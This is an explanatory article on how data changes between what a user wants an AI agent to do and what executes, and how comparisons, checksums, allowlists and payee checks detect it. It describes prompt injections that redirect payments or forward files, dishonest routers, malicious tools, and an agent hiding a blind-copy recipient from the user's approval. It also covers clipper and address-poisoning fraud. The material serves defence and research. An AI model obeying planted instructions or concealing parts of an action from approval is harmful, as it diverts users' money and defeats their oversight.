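# Detecting AI agents that silently alter data between intended and executed actions

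## Where can data change between the intended action and the executed one?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command shell, a file editor or an API (an interface through which one program uses another). The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, extracts structured instructions called tool calls from that text, passes them on for execution and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next step. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments. To make a payment, for example, the model might call `make_payment` with an account number, a payment reference and an amount.

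*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a cooking assistant. A user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose a recipe, checks what is already in the pantry and orders the rest. The model produces each new call from the original request, the results of earlier calls and whatever the agent has kept in memory from earlier sessions.

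A mistake in a chatbot's answer usually affects only the text. When the model operates real software, the same mistake can delete a file or make an unintended transfer, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*. Some of these failures produce an error message, which leads someone to investigate. A silent alteration is a difference between the intended and the executed action that neither an error message nor the agent's own report reveals. For example, a user who reads "invoice paid" has no reason to check the payment.

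Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and invoices. The model receives this text in the same stream as the user's request and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in such material to change what the agent does. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an inbox in which one email contains an order to forward all files to an outside address.

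### Five versions of one payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, "INV 2041", for 1,250 euros and email the supplier a confirmation. The supplier's account number ends in 4417. By the time the money moves, the payment has existed in five versions.

| Version | Where it exists | What it contains if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | In the user's mind and the wording of the request | Pay this supplier what the invoice asks |
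| Emitted | In the model's output | A call with the account ending in 4417, the reference "INV 2041" and the amount 1250 |
| Approved | On the card or screen where the user agreed | The supplier's name, the account and 1,250 euros |
| Received | In the payment program, once it has read the call | The same three values as in the emitted call |
| Stored | In the bank's records | A transfer of 1,250 euros to the account ending in 4417 |

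Some harnesses run some calls without asking anyone for approval. There is then no approved version, and the emitted call goes straight to the program.

The model can change data between the intended action and the call it emits. An attacker may have planted a line in the supplier's email thread saying that the supplier has moved to another bank, leading the model to copy an account ending in 9082 into the call. The model can also make mistakes without an attacker, such as misreading 1,250 as 12,500. An agent that works through the screen may click the wrong payee, and Chen and colleagues add that a short delay can leave it acting on a window that has changed since it last looked. The model may also write one value in its reasoning and another in its call. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of similarities in how models use tools, has a label for calls in which the tool is right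 but the argument differs from the declared one. The label does not indicate whether the mismatch was a slip or the model's own choice.

The call can change again before the user approves it. Many agents reach the model provider through an intermediary, called a router or relay, that offers several providers behind one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router holds every prompt, response and tool input in plain text, and that the agent cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute. A dishonest router can therefore replace 4417 with 9082 after the model has output the right number. The user sees a card that shows either the unfamiliar account or only the supplier's name and the amount, and approves it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought and collected routers and caught a few of them injecting malicious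 code.

The card can mislead even when the call is intact, because the description the user approves may leave out part of the call. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a compromised agent emails a report to the user's boss and blind-copies an address the attacker controls, but its description of the action omits the blind copy. The confirmation email to the supplier could gain a hidden recipient in the same way.

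After approval, the call passes through several hops on its way to the payment program. At each hop, one program writes the call out and the next reads it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways ordinary software changes a call at a hop, including dropping or splitting an argument. Suppose the payment program expects an account, a reference and an amount, in that order, and the user has approved a payment of 1,250 euros with the reference "INV 2041". If a hop splits the reference at its space, the program reads "INV" as the reference and 2041 as the amount. If it ignores the leftover 1250, it pays 2,041 euros and returns a success message. This software fault involves no attacker, but an attacker who controls the agent can also try to make the executed call differ from the approved one by replacing it after the user agrees.

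The payment program itself can also change the data. *MalTool* (2026) studies tools that an attacker writes and uploads to a public platform, and that users then install and agents select during normal tasks. Such a tool could receive the right account and amount, send the money to 9082 instead, and return "paid". A program with no malicious code can also alter a payment. For instance, if it writes 1,250 euros in the continental European style, as 1.250, to a bank system that treats the dot as a decimal point, the supplier receives 1.25 euros.

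Three causes in this list (the planted email, the router and the malicious tool) produce the same bank record, a transfer of 1,250 euros to the account ending in 9082. This example shows why Chen and colleagues insist on separating where a failure becomes visible from where its cause entered. Someone with only the bank record can tell that the money went to the wrong account, but not who diverted it.

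### What a comparison can reveal

Every method of detecting such changes compares a later version of the data or action with a reference copy, which is the version the monitor trusts. A detector therefore cannot catch a change that happened before it took its reference copy. A monitor that records the call on arrival at the harness and later compares it with the bank's records will catch the split reference and the malicious tool. It will miss the router's substitution and the planted bank details, because its reference copy already contains 9082.

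Checking data on each transfer doesn't catch changes made between transfers, a problem network engineers met long before there were AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at MIT that protected data with a checksum, a short number computed from the data, on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, but not while the data was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps happened after the gateway had checked the incoming data and before it computed a new checksum for the next hop, so every check passed. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

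As a remedy, Saltzer and colleagues propose an end-to-end check, in which the receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to the origin for comparison with the original. This covers every step in between, including faults nobody thought of. But the check only compares the copy with the original, so it can't detect errors that were already in the original file.

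Digests and digital signatures make such comparisons practical for tool calls. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it by the property that changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. It doesn't detect changes made before signing, so if the harness signs a call that already contains 9082, the signature will still verify.

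The third tool is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing an action so that equal actions have equal text. Without one, digests raise false alarms. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format of named values, and JSON lets a program write the amount as 1250 or 1250.00 and put it before or after the account number. The payment is the same and the digests differ. In Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *RFC 8785*, a published scheme for JSON, the rules strip the spaces between elements, sort the names and fix one way of writing each number. Kodathala and colleagues build on it: they reduce a tool call to a description Δ of its effect and compute the digest

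h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where JCS is the canonical form of that scheme and SHA-256 a standard digest function. The scheme leaves the text inside quotation marks exactly as it is, however. An account number with spaces and the same number without them have different digests unless some earlier step knows what an account number is, and no sorting rule will turn two polite wordings of the confirmation email into one.

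### Four integrity properties

Comparisons need a standard for correct execution, and Qu and colleagues argue that the field has lacked one. They compare agents to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source prescribes, and an agent likewise translates a request in ordinary language into calls and then into operations on a computer. They trace the threats to this translation to two sources, untrusted data that the agent reads and untrusted tools that it runs, and derive four properties, which they collectively call intent-to-execution integrity.

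Tool Integrity requires every skill, plugin or script to stay within its declared interface and documented behaviour, so the payment tool that diverts money violates it. Instruction Integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, so an agent that obeys an order inside an invoice violates it. Data Flow Integrity concerns provenance, the record of where a value came from, and requires that arguments carry only values that the rules allow to flow there. Qu and colleagues give the example of a debugging report to a teammate that ends up containing secret settings from the user's machine. For the payment, a rule might require account numbers to come from the company's supplier register and never from an email.

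Judgment Integrity is the odd one, since an agent can break it without obeying any planted order. A paper that praises itself may win a better score from a reviewing agent. Let q be the user's request, d the outside material the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. The property then requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every addition δ to the material that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. That last condition matters for the invoice. If an attacker forges the account number on the invoice itself, a perfectly careful reader would report the forged number, so Judgment Integrity does not forbid the agent to use it. Only a rule about provenance helps.

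Qu and colleagues argue that four integrity properties leave an adversary nothing to corrupt, because together they cover the three things an agent can do at each step. The agent can read data and reach a decision, which Judgment Integrity protects. It can construct an action, where an adversary could either cause the wrong call, which Instruction Integrity prevents, or get the wrong data into the call's arguments, which Data Flow Integrity prevents. Or it can execute the action by invoking a component, which Tool Integrity covers.

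The argument is only as complete as its list of operations, and for the invoice that list has gaps. A router rewrites the call between construction and execution, and Tool Integrity would have to be extended beyond skills, plugins and scripts to cover it. The property also covers only misbehaviour caused by an attack. A model that misreads 1,250 as 12,500 by mistake arguably satisfies all four conditions: the user did order a payment, no forbidden data moved, no adversary influenced the decision, and the tool worked as documented. The split reference also satisfies them if the shell split it according to its published rules.

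Qu and colleagues then grade eleven existing defences by their designs, and none fully enforces all four properties. CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and tracks where values come from, gets full marks for Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity and none for the other two. IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, built for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, address all four properties, but only with mechanisms that rely on heuristics or offer no full guarantee. Combining defences has limited benefit. A correctly chosen call can still invoke a malicious tool, a well-confined tool can still receive the wrong arguments, and none of the eleven guarantees Judgment Integrity.

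### Two meanings of "intent"

Qu and colleagues treat intent as the user's goal. Yang and colleagues treat it as the emitted call, "not the LLM's or the user's goal". Their term "intent-execution correspondence" means that the executed action matches the one the emitted call denotes. They have good reason to define intent this way, because it separates damage done between the call and its execution from mistakes made by the model.

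The two definitions classify the same payments differently. If planted bank details lead the model to emit 9082 and the bank pays 9082, Qu and colleagues see a violation, but under Yang and colleagues' definition the call executed as intended. The split reference is a violation only under Yang and colleagues' definition, because the executed action differs from the emitted call but no attack took place. Two teams using different definitions could therefore report different tampering rates for the same payments, even if they agreed on all the facts.

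Other reference points lie in between. Kodathala and colleagues require the execution to have the effect that the user approved. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, allows a call only if the authority for its protected fields, the authority for its exact effect and the authority to run it all refer to the same action manifest, a record of the specific action. In 400 test episodes on code repositories, he observed no call that escaped these checks, and 231 episodes ended with the task safely completed.

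An early reference copy covers more of the path, but it is harder to compare with the executed action. A program can check the text of the emitted call against what arrived, but the user's goal, "pay this invoice", contains no account number. Siu and colleagues stress that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. They say a checker would need to know which inputs the agent followed, where those inputs came from and what objective the action serves, though they present these as theoretical requirements to be approximated in practice. If the supplier really has moved to another bank, a monitor that relies on the old supplier register would flag the payment to 9082 as tampering, even though the user would consider it correct.

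## How are substitutions caught in account numbers and wallet addresses?

Thieves were swapping payment details long before agents made payments, so these attacks and the defences against them have a track record. Clipboard-hijacking malware, also called a clipper, runs in the background of a victim's computer and watches the clipboard, which holds copied text. It usually targets people who pay in cryptocurrency. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a payment goes to a wallet address, a string of 40 characters made up of the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Almost everyone copies this string from a website or a message and pastes it into their wallet, the program that sends the money. A clipper recognises the address by its format and replaces it with the attacker's own before the user pastes. The payment goes through without an error message, and nobody can reverse it. An agent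 that uses the same clipboard runs the same risk.

A substitute address is easy to spot if it barely resembles the original. A clipper called Clipsa, which stole at least $36,000 worth of bitcoin in 2018 and 2019, tried to match only the first two and last two characters of the original address. In *EthClipper*, Ivanov and Yan (2021) built a research prototype that replaced the copied address with whichever one from a large, pre-generated stock was most similar to it at both ends.

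The prototype exploits hardware wallet owners' habit of checking only part of an address. Ivanov and Yan observed that owners check at most the first four and last four characters, and that some check none. Wallet programs encourage this. MetaMask, one of the most popular, replaced 80% of each address on the screen with an ellipsis. Eight characters have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations, few enough for an attacker to own an address matching most of them. Ivanov and Yan estimated that in about three months, five office computers could prepare a ten-character match for half of all addresses. All 40 characters have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations, so a person who compared every character would catch any substitute.

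This mattered most for hardware wallets, small devices that keep the owner's secret key off the internet. The device shows the recipient and the amount on its own screen and signs the payment only after the owner presses a button, so malware on the computer cannot steal the key or sign anything. Ivanov and Yan ran the prototype three times with each of four devices from three makers, and it worked every time. The devices functioned correctly, displaying and signing the address they had received, and the user could check that address only against the page from which they had copied the intended one. All three makers confirmed the danger, and Ledger's head of security research replied that the company had already discussed the problem without finding a satisfactory solution.

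These trials show that the substitution works technically, but they don't measure how many people would fall for it. Ivanov and Yan cite a small earlier study by Almutairi and Al-Megren in which 30% of people using a KeepKey device failed to notice a substituted Bitcoin address, even though it shared only 20% of its characters with the original.

Clippers are still in circulation. In June 2026, SC Media's *Malware campaign uses VirusTotal manipulation, legitimate news sites to gain reputation* described one that the security firm Check Point had investigated. Few antivirus products detected it, and suspected fake accounts had voted in its favor on VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts and user comments on files. The same month, SoylentNews republished a news report on another clipper, found by Microsoft, that spreads through USB drives and takes screenshots as well as replacing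 addresses. Losses from clippers are hard to count because the substitution happens on the victim's computer. Researchers can measure a related fraud because it leaves traces on the public blockchain.

### Lookalike addresses in the payment history

Address poisoning needs no malware. Attackers watch the blockchain for a payment, generate an address that begins and ends like the recipient's, and make a transfer that puts the lookalike in the payer's transaction history. The transfer may be a tiny amount of real money, a counterfeit token with a familiar-looking name, or a payment of zero. Many tokens let anyone record a zero payment from someone else's address, so the payer can appear to have paid the lookalike before. When the payer next wants to pay the same recipient, they may copy the wrong address from their history.

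*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who first sent 0.05 ether to the correct address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, an address with the same first four and last six characters appeared in the victim's history. About an hour later, the victim sent 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, worth about $70 million, to the lookalike address.

In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) searched transfers from July 2022 to June 2024 on Ethereum and on Binance Smart Chain, a cheaper blockchain with the same address format. They counted 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses. In 6,633 cases the money reached an attacker, for total losses of at least $83.8 million. Payers more often chose a lookalike address that matched more characters or appeared earlier than competing lookalikes. One large group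 of attackers appears to generate its addresses on graphics processors, which suggests that the computing effort Ivanov and Yan had estimated was not an obstacle.

The detector behind these numbers starts from a genuine payment in a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. It searches the next 20 minutes for transfers that link the payer to an address resembling the genuine recipient's. On an outside dataset, it found 97.2% of the attacks (recall) and flagged nothing else (100% precision).

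Such scores are possible because the detector has a good reference copy, the genuine recipient's address, which the blockchain stores permanently. Chance resemblance is also rare. Dau and colleagues use a similar rule that requires at least three matching characters at each end, and two unrelated addresses agree on six given characters only about once in 16.8 million (16⁶) cases. But finding planted lookalikes in a ledger doesn't stop anyone from copying one. To prevent that, a wallet would have to run the comparison before sending and warn the user that a new recipient's address closely resembles an earlier one.

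Dau and colleagues count 4,209 payments to lookalike addresses on Ethereum alone between November 2022 and May 2025, worth about $166 million. The $70 million transfer makes up about 42% of that total. Their study also covers ether and 100 tokens, whereas Tsuchiya and colleagues start from stablecoin payments, so the higher total is not evidence that the fraud doubled.

Address poisoning attempts became cheaper in December 2025, when an upgrade lowered transaction costs, according to Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum*. Transfers of less than a cent in the stablecoin USDT rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after, although some of these are harmless. Only about one poisoning attempt in 10,000 on Ethereum succeeds, but one success can pay for many failures. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Alert* quotes the anti-fraud service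 Scam Sniffer on a victim who lost $50 million in December 2025 and another who lost $12.25 million a month later.

Sending a small test payment first is a common precaution, but it fails if the test also goes to the lookalike address, because a successful test shows only that the address can receive money. Protos' *Copy, Paste, Rekt* describes a user who sent a test to the attacker's address, did not properly confirm where it had gone, and then lost more than $350,000.

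### What a checksum catches

An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, contains two check digits computed from the rest of the number. Any program can repeat the calculation to check for alterations without a reference copy. In the sample IBAN GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, GB is the country, 82 the check digits, WEST the bank, 123456 the branch and 98765432 the account.

The program first moves the first four characters to the end:

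WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 GB82

It then turns each letter into a number, counting from A = 10 to Z = 35. W becomes 32, E 14, S 28, T 29, G 16 and B 11:

3214282912345698765432161182

Finally it divides by 97 and expects a remainder of 1. The division works in pieces, with each remainder placed in front of the next few digits:

| Remainder carried over | Next digits | Number to divide by 97 | New remainder |
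|---|---|---|---|
| none | 321428291 | 321428291 | 70 |
| 70 | 2345698 | 702345698 | 29 |
| 29 | 7654321 | 297654321 | 24 |
| 24 | 61182 | 2461182 | 1 |

The last remainder is 1, so the IBAN passes. If someone types the account number with a final 3 instead of a 2, the long number grows by 1,000,000, the remainder becomes 28, and the check fails. The check catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits, because 97 is prime and these errors never change the long number by a multiple of it. A random replacement is roughly equally likely to leave any of the 97 possible remainders, so about 1 in 97 passes.

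An attacker, however, would use a real account number rather than a random one. Suppose the attacker holds account 98769082 at the same branch. When the account was opened, the bank computed its check digits. With 00 in their place, the remainder is 14, and 98 − 14 gives 84. The full number, GB84 WEST 1234 5698 7690 82, leaves a remainder of 1, as every valid IBAN does. The attacker's account therefore always passes, because the calculation tests only whether the number is well formed, not whether it belongs to the intended payee.

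Ethereum had no comparable checksum until 2016, after wallets and users had already adopted plain addresses (Fourmilab, 2021). The checksum had to fit into the 40 characters that existing software accepted, so it is encoded in which letters are capitalized. A program computes a digest of the lowercase address. For each letter in the address, it reads a particular bit of the digest and capitalizes the letter only if the bit is 1. The receiving program repeats the calculation and rejects an address with capitals in the wrong places.

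The specification, number 55 of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, puts the chance that a mistyped address passes at 0.0247%, or about 1 in 4,000. One can derive this figure from the format. Of the 16 possible characters, ten are digits, which have no capitals and pass automatically. The other six are letters, which have the right case by luck half the time. One character therefore passes with probability 10/16 + (6/16 × 1/2) = 13/16, and all 40 pass with probability

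(13/16)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.000247.

The checksum in a wallet address's capital letters is about 42 times better than the IBAN check against random errors, but no better against theft, because an attacker's software computes the right capitals for the attacker's address. Ivanov and Yan still advise users to compare capitals, since a lookalike address will probably have them in different places, and matching those too would take the attacker far more computation. Users can only make this comparison if they have the original address.

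### Comparing the value with a trusted copy

A program can detect a clipper by recording the address the user copies and raising an alarm if a different one appears in the payment form. Ivanov and Yan propose a simpler version, in which wallets notify users whenever an Ethereum address enters the clipboard. Two notifications after a single copy would give the user a reason to stop. Ivanov and Yan did not measure how many users would react, and users may stop reading the notifications if they get one for every legitimate copy. A program that compares addresses must also store its record where the malware can't change it, or the malware could replace both versions. The comparison can't detect address poisoning, because the user copies the lookalike address themselves.

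An allowlist is a list of approved payees whose details someone has already checked. Etherscan advises users to keep frequent recipients in their wallet's address book, and Protos considers this far safer than copying addresses from a website that displays transactions. With an agent, the model can name the supplier while the payment program looks up the account number in the list, so a planted email can no longer provide the number.

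The list doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong supplier on it. An entry is also reliable only if someone checked it properly when adding it. If a clipper replaces an address while the user is saving it, later payments to that supplier all go to the attacker and still match the list. Payment details for new suppliers, and for existing ones who change banks, therefore need a separate confirmation, such as a call to a phone number the company already had.

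If a payee isn't on any list, the payee's bank still has another reference copy to check against, the account holder's name. Since 9 October 2025, an EU regulation has required payment providers in the euro area to offer this check, as Kirchmann explains in *Verification of Payee*. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank. That bank compares the name with the one on the account and reports a match, a close match or no match. The payer sees the result before authorising the payment and can still go ahead if the names don't match. By April 2026, 2,743 providers in the euro area had joined the European Payments Council's scheme for these checks, according to its *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026).

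Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a fraud the check can stop, in which criminals use the name of a payee the payer knows but replace the account number. The diverted invoice is one such fraud, and the supplier's name won't match the account ending in 9082 if that account is in the attacker's name. The check won't catch the fraud if the attacker supplies both the name and the account number. If a forged invoice asks for payment to a "new billing partner" that the attacker owns, an agent that copies both details will get a full match. A payment code that the bank ties to the amount and payee wouldn't help either, since the payer would be approving the attacker's details.

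### How well name matching works

Banks and their suppliers have published match rates, but these don't measure how many substitutions the checks detect. Worldline's *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* reported 61% full matches, 25% close matches and 14% without a match when the rule took effect. These are Worldline's own figures, and it sells name-matching software. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* cites a similar result from STET Sepamail, which handles the checks for a majority of French banks. In its first month, 80% of 180 million transactions produced a match or partial match, and up to 36 million did not.

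Most of those 36 million must have been honest payments, for example by customers who entered a shop's trading name instead of its legal one. Suppose, for illustration, that one transfer in 10,000 goes to a fraudster and that the check flags all of them. A million transfers would include 100 diverted ones, but at Worldline's rate 140,000 would have no match, so only one warning in 1,400 would point to fraud. A payer who has seen several harmless warnings may well click through one that points to fraud.

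Natixis CIB found that the checks had little effect on the number of transfers, which eased fears that confusing warnings would make people abandon payments. But the finding could also mean that people ignore the warnings.

A February 2026 survey in Latvia provides better evidence that the warnings change what people do. According to Latvijas Banka, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those, about a third of the population, said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. However, the answers are self-reported, and an incorrect transfer may be a mistyped number as easily as a fraud. The survey supports the claim that name matching catches mistakes, but the share of diverted payments it stops is still unknown.

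When an agent makes the payment, someone has to decide in advance how it should handle an imperfect name match. At Worldline's rates, an agent that stops for anything less than a full match would interrupt 39% of payments. One that stops only when there is no match would interrupt 14%, but would let through a payment to an attacker whose account name is close to the supplier's.

### The conditions behind these checks

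Account numbers and wallet addresses are easy to check because they have a known format and each payment has only one correct value. A program that also has a trusted copy of that value can catch a substitution even if the substitute is a valid account.

Account numbers and wallet addresses follow a fixed format, so a program can find an account number in a form and compute its checksum. The format also lets clipper malware find an address in the clipboard. Only one value is correct, so a program can treat any difference as an error and raise few false alarms. Names can't be compared this way because "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller" may be the same company. Banks therefore need a category for close matches, and a quarter of Worldline's results fell into it.

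A copy of an account number or wallet address can be trusted only if the attacker could not have written it. Transaction histories are unreliable because strangers can add entries to them, and emailed invoices are unreliable too. A supplier register can be trusted if the company checked its entries and controls who can change them.

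## How often does ordinary software change a correct call before it runs?

Account numbers usually pass through software unchanged because they consist of letters and digits, which few programs treat specially. Shell commands are more likely to change. A shell is a program that runs commands written as text, and coding agents use one to test programs, edit files and save their work. Their commands are full of quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks. Several programs along the way give these characters special meanings, so a correct command can change before it runs.

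Public bug reports hint at the problem. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) classifies more than 3,800 bugs in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and places 25% of them at the stage where a command runs. But people report only the failures they notice. Yang and colleagues instead took 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions and checked what the programs on the path would have received.

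### Five hops and one commit message

The meaning of an emitted call depends on the tool's description. If the description says the tool runs Bash, a common shell, the call means what it would mean in Bash. For a command, the intended action includes the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working folder, any settings that matter for the task, and the input. For a structured tool such as `make_payment`, the intended action is the values of the arguments.

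A shell command crosses five hops:

| Hop | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The harness writes out the arguments of the model's tool call |
| Host wrapper | The harness adds text of its own and starts a shell with the command |
| Shell parse | The shell splits the text into a program name and arguments |
| Process interface | The operating system hands the arguments to the program |
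| Target parser | The program works out what each argument means |

Let *a* be the intended action and *rᵢ* the action that the receiver at hop *i* reads. The call has intent-execution correspondence if *rᵢ* = *a* at every hop. If not, the first divergence is the earliest hop where the two differ:

FD = min { *i* : *rᵢ* ≠ *a* }.

Suppose an agent on a Windows computer saves its work with git, a program that stores successive versions of files. It runs `git commit -m 'Fix "save" button'`, where the text after `-m` is a message describing the change. The shell, Windows PowerShell 5.1, reads the message correctly. To start git, PowerShell joins the arguments into a single string, as Microsoft's *about_Parsing* explains, and version 5.1 puts double quotation marks around the message because it contains spaces. The string now contains `"Fix "save" button"`. Git splits the string back into arguments,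 treating all four quotation marks as delimiters and dropping them. The first divergence is therefore at the process interface, where PowerShell passes the arguments to git. Git stores the message as `Fix save button` and reports success.

Yang and colleagues classify a change as silent if the tool result returned to the agent contains no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. The commit message example meets this definition. Because the definition covers only the tool result, an agent might still notice a "silent" change later, for instance by listing its recent commits.

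### Four ways a hop changes a call

The commit message lost its quotation marks through what Yang and colleagues call quote consumption, in which a program reads the text a second time and removes marks that belong to the content. A slightly different message would have caused an arity change, which is a change in the number of arguments. With `Fix "save as" button`, the space between "save" and "as" is treated as outside the quotation marks, so git receives the message `Fix save` and a separate argument, `as button`. Git treats the second argument as a file name and usually reports that no such file exists. The split payment reference "INV 2041" was also an arity change.

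In re-expansion, a program replaces text that should have stayed as it was. A batch file, an older type of Windows script, replaces `%PATH%` with a list of folders even if the agent meant those six characters literally. When a person is typing into Bash, it similarly replaces `!x` with the last command that began with x.

The fourth mechanism, truncation, cuts text short. The Windows command interpreter cmd.exe ends a command at its first line break. Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters (strictly, units of the UTF-16 text encoding). Git Bash also merges pairs of backslashes into single ones, which Yang and colleagues count as truncation. For example, if an agent writes a Python program containing the folder name `'C:\\new'`, Python reads the two backslashes as one, giving the folder C:\new. But if a hop has already merged them, Python reads `\n`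 as a line break, which splits the folder name across two lines.

### Checking a command without running it

Rerunning a recorded command could delete or overwrite files a second time, and the result may differ because the computer has changed since. To see what happens to the command without executing it, Yang and colleagues use what they call a witness, which replaces only the program that would execute the command. The harness still starts the shell in the same way, but the replacement program just reports the text it receives.

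Before Bash runs a command passed to it, it reads the file named in the setting BASH_ENV. The witness for Bash is that file, which Bash reads after the command has passed through the harness's wrapper. For PowerShell, the witness first works out which script PowerShell would run, using the rules PowerShell applies to its own command line. It then goes through the script without running it, starts a harmless probe in place of each outside program, such as git, and records the arguments the probe receives. This works only for arguments with fixed values.

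Comparing the text the agent sent with the text the hop received character by character would raise false alarms. For example, Bash reads `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` as the same word, so merging the backslashes is harmless inside double quotation marks, but it changes the word inside single ones. Yang and colleagues therefore use the receiver's own parser, the part of the program that works out what a text means, and treat two texts as the same if they parse the same way. For Bash they compare the operators, words and embedded blocks of text; for PowerShell, the structure of the script; and for other programs, the list of arguments. The comparison gave a result for 99.98% of the 32,259 Bash calls.

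When a command fails with an error message, the detector also has to determine whether the agent's original text was wrong. It first has the interpreter parse that text without executing it. If the text does not parse, the model made the mistake. If it parses, the detector sends it through the witness, and any difference suggests that the path changed the text. An error on line 12 of a ten-line command also suggests this, because the harness must have added the extra lines. The text may also parse and arrive intact but start another interpreter, where the error occurs.

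Yang and colleagues then test the diagnosis by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh, isolated copy of the task, with only the suspected hop repaired. If the task now succeeds, the hop caused the failure.

The replay also reveals changes that an earlier change had hidden. One way of starting PowerShell, which appends the agent's command to PowerShell's own command line, damages commands at both the host wrapper and the process interface. This damage caused 69 task failures. Yang and colleagues fixed 31 of them by repairing the wrapper alone, and the other 38 by also repairing the process interface. Repairing only the process interface fixed none, so testing each repair separately would have made that interface look harmless.

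To test the detector, Yang and colleagues introduced seven known faults, one at a time, on a path that otherwise delivered 24 test inputs unchanged. The fault changed what the program received in 30 of the 168 combinations of fault and input. The detector identified the correct hop in all 30 and raised no alarm in the other 138.

### What happened in the recorded sessions

Six developers at one company produced the main set of calls over 11 weeks, using Claude Code and Codex on Windows. Most shell commands are short and plain, and nothing on the path alters them. Yang and colleagues therefore report most of their rates for "exposed" calls, which contain something a hop might change. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, an embedded block of text (a heredoc), or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts an outside program with a fixed argument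 that is empty or contains a double quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

| Calls | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Bash calls, main Windows set | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed PowerShell calls, main Windows set | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |
| All shell calls, main Windows set | 1,199 of 47,828 | 2.5% |
| Exposed calls of two outside developers, Windows | 7 of 657 | 1.1% |
| Codex calls from the outside developers, Linux | 0 of 161,214 | 0% |

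The study's headline figure of 12.0% covers only commands selected for being at risk. No Bash call outside this exposed group changed, so the rate across all recorded Windows calls is about one in forty. Changes were still common enough for many developers to encounter one, occurring in 65 of the 199 sessions that had an exposed call and in 23 of the 27 sessions with at least 100 Bash calls.

Backslash pairs caused most of the changes to Bash calls. Two thirds of the calls that contained a pair changed, as did every call of 8,000 characters or more. Of the 902 changed calls, 674 ran in their changed form, the repair described below rerouted 227, and one did not get past the approval prompt. The wrapper had merged backslashes in 663 of the 674, and 535 of these (80.7%) ran the wrong action without any reported error. The other 11 of the 674 were missing their endings, and all of them failed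 with an error.

The true rate in these sessions was probably higher. Yang and colleagues replayed the commands with the shortest wrapper text the harness generates, but the wrapper in a real session can be longer and push a command over the length limit. They found 306 commands that had failed with a parse error although the agent's text was valid. The short wrapper delivered 231 of these intact, and only the longer wrapper from the original session damaged them.

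The rate also depends heavily on the developer and the task. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, which Yang and colleagues had not used before, only about 1% of exposed calls changed, all of them silently. These changes were of the same two kinds and happened at the same hop as in the main set, which supports the diagnosis. But the lower rate makes 12.0% a poor estimate for other developers.

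### Linux, other harnesses and structured tools

The Linux results show that the shell itself rarely causes the changes. On Linux, a harness can pass the whole command to Bash as one argument, and every command passed this way arrived as written. This was true of the 161,214 calls in the table, another 4,012 from nine developers, and 1,779 from tests of four harnesses. Changes appeared only where the harness processed the command before passing it to Bash.

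The Terminus-2 harness types commands into Bash as a person would, so Bash applies its shortcuts for human typists. It treats a tab as a request to complete a word, and an exclamation mark can call up an earlier command. Yang and colleagues searched 4,434 public benchmark runs by Terminus-2 and a related harness for typed input that could trigger either shortcut. They found 245 cases, and the input was changed in 186 of them. OpenHands, SWE-ReX and Aider also altered some commands on Linux because they escaped special characters, split and rejoined the text, or passed Bash commands to a different shell.

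All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call on at least one system. Some of this evidence comes from 20 inputs that Yang and colleagues chose for their awkward characters, so it shows that a harness can change a call but doesn't measure how often that happens. On Windows, Qwen Code passed commands to cmd.exe, and 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program.

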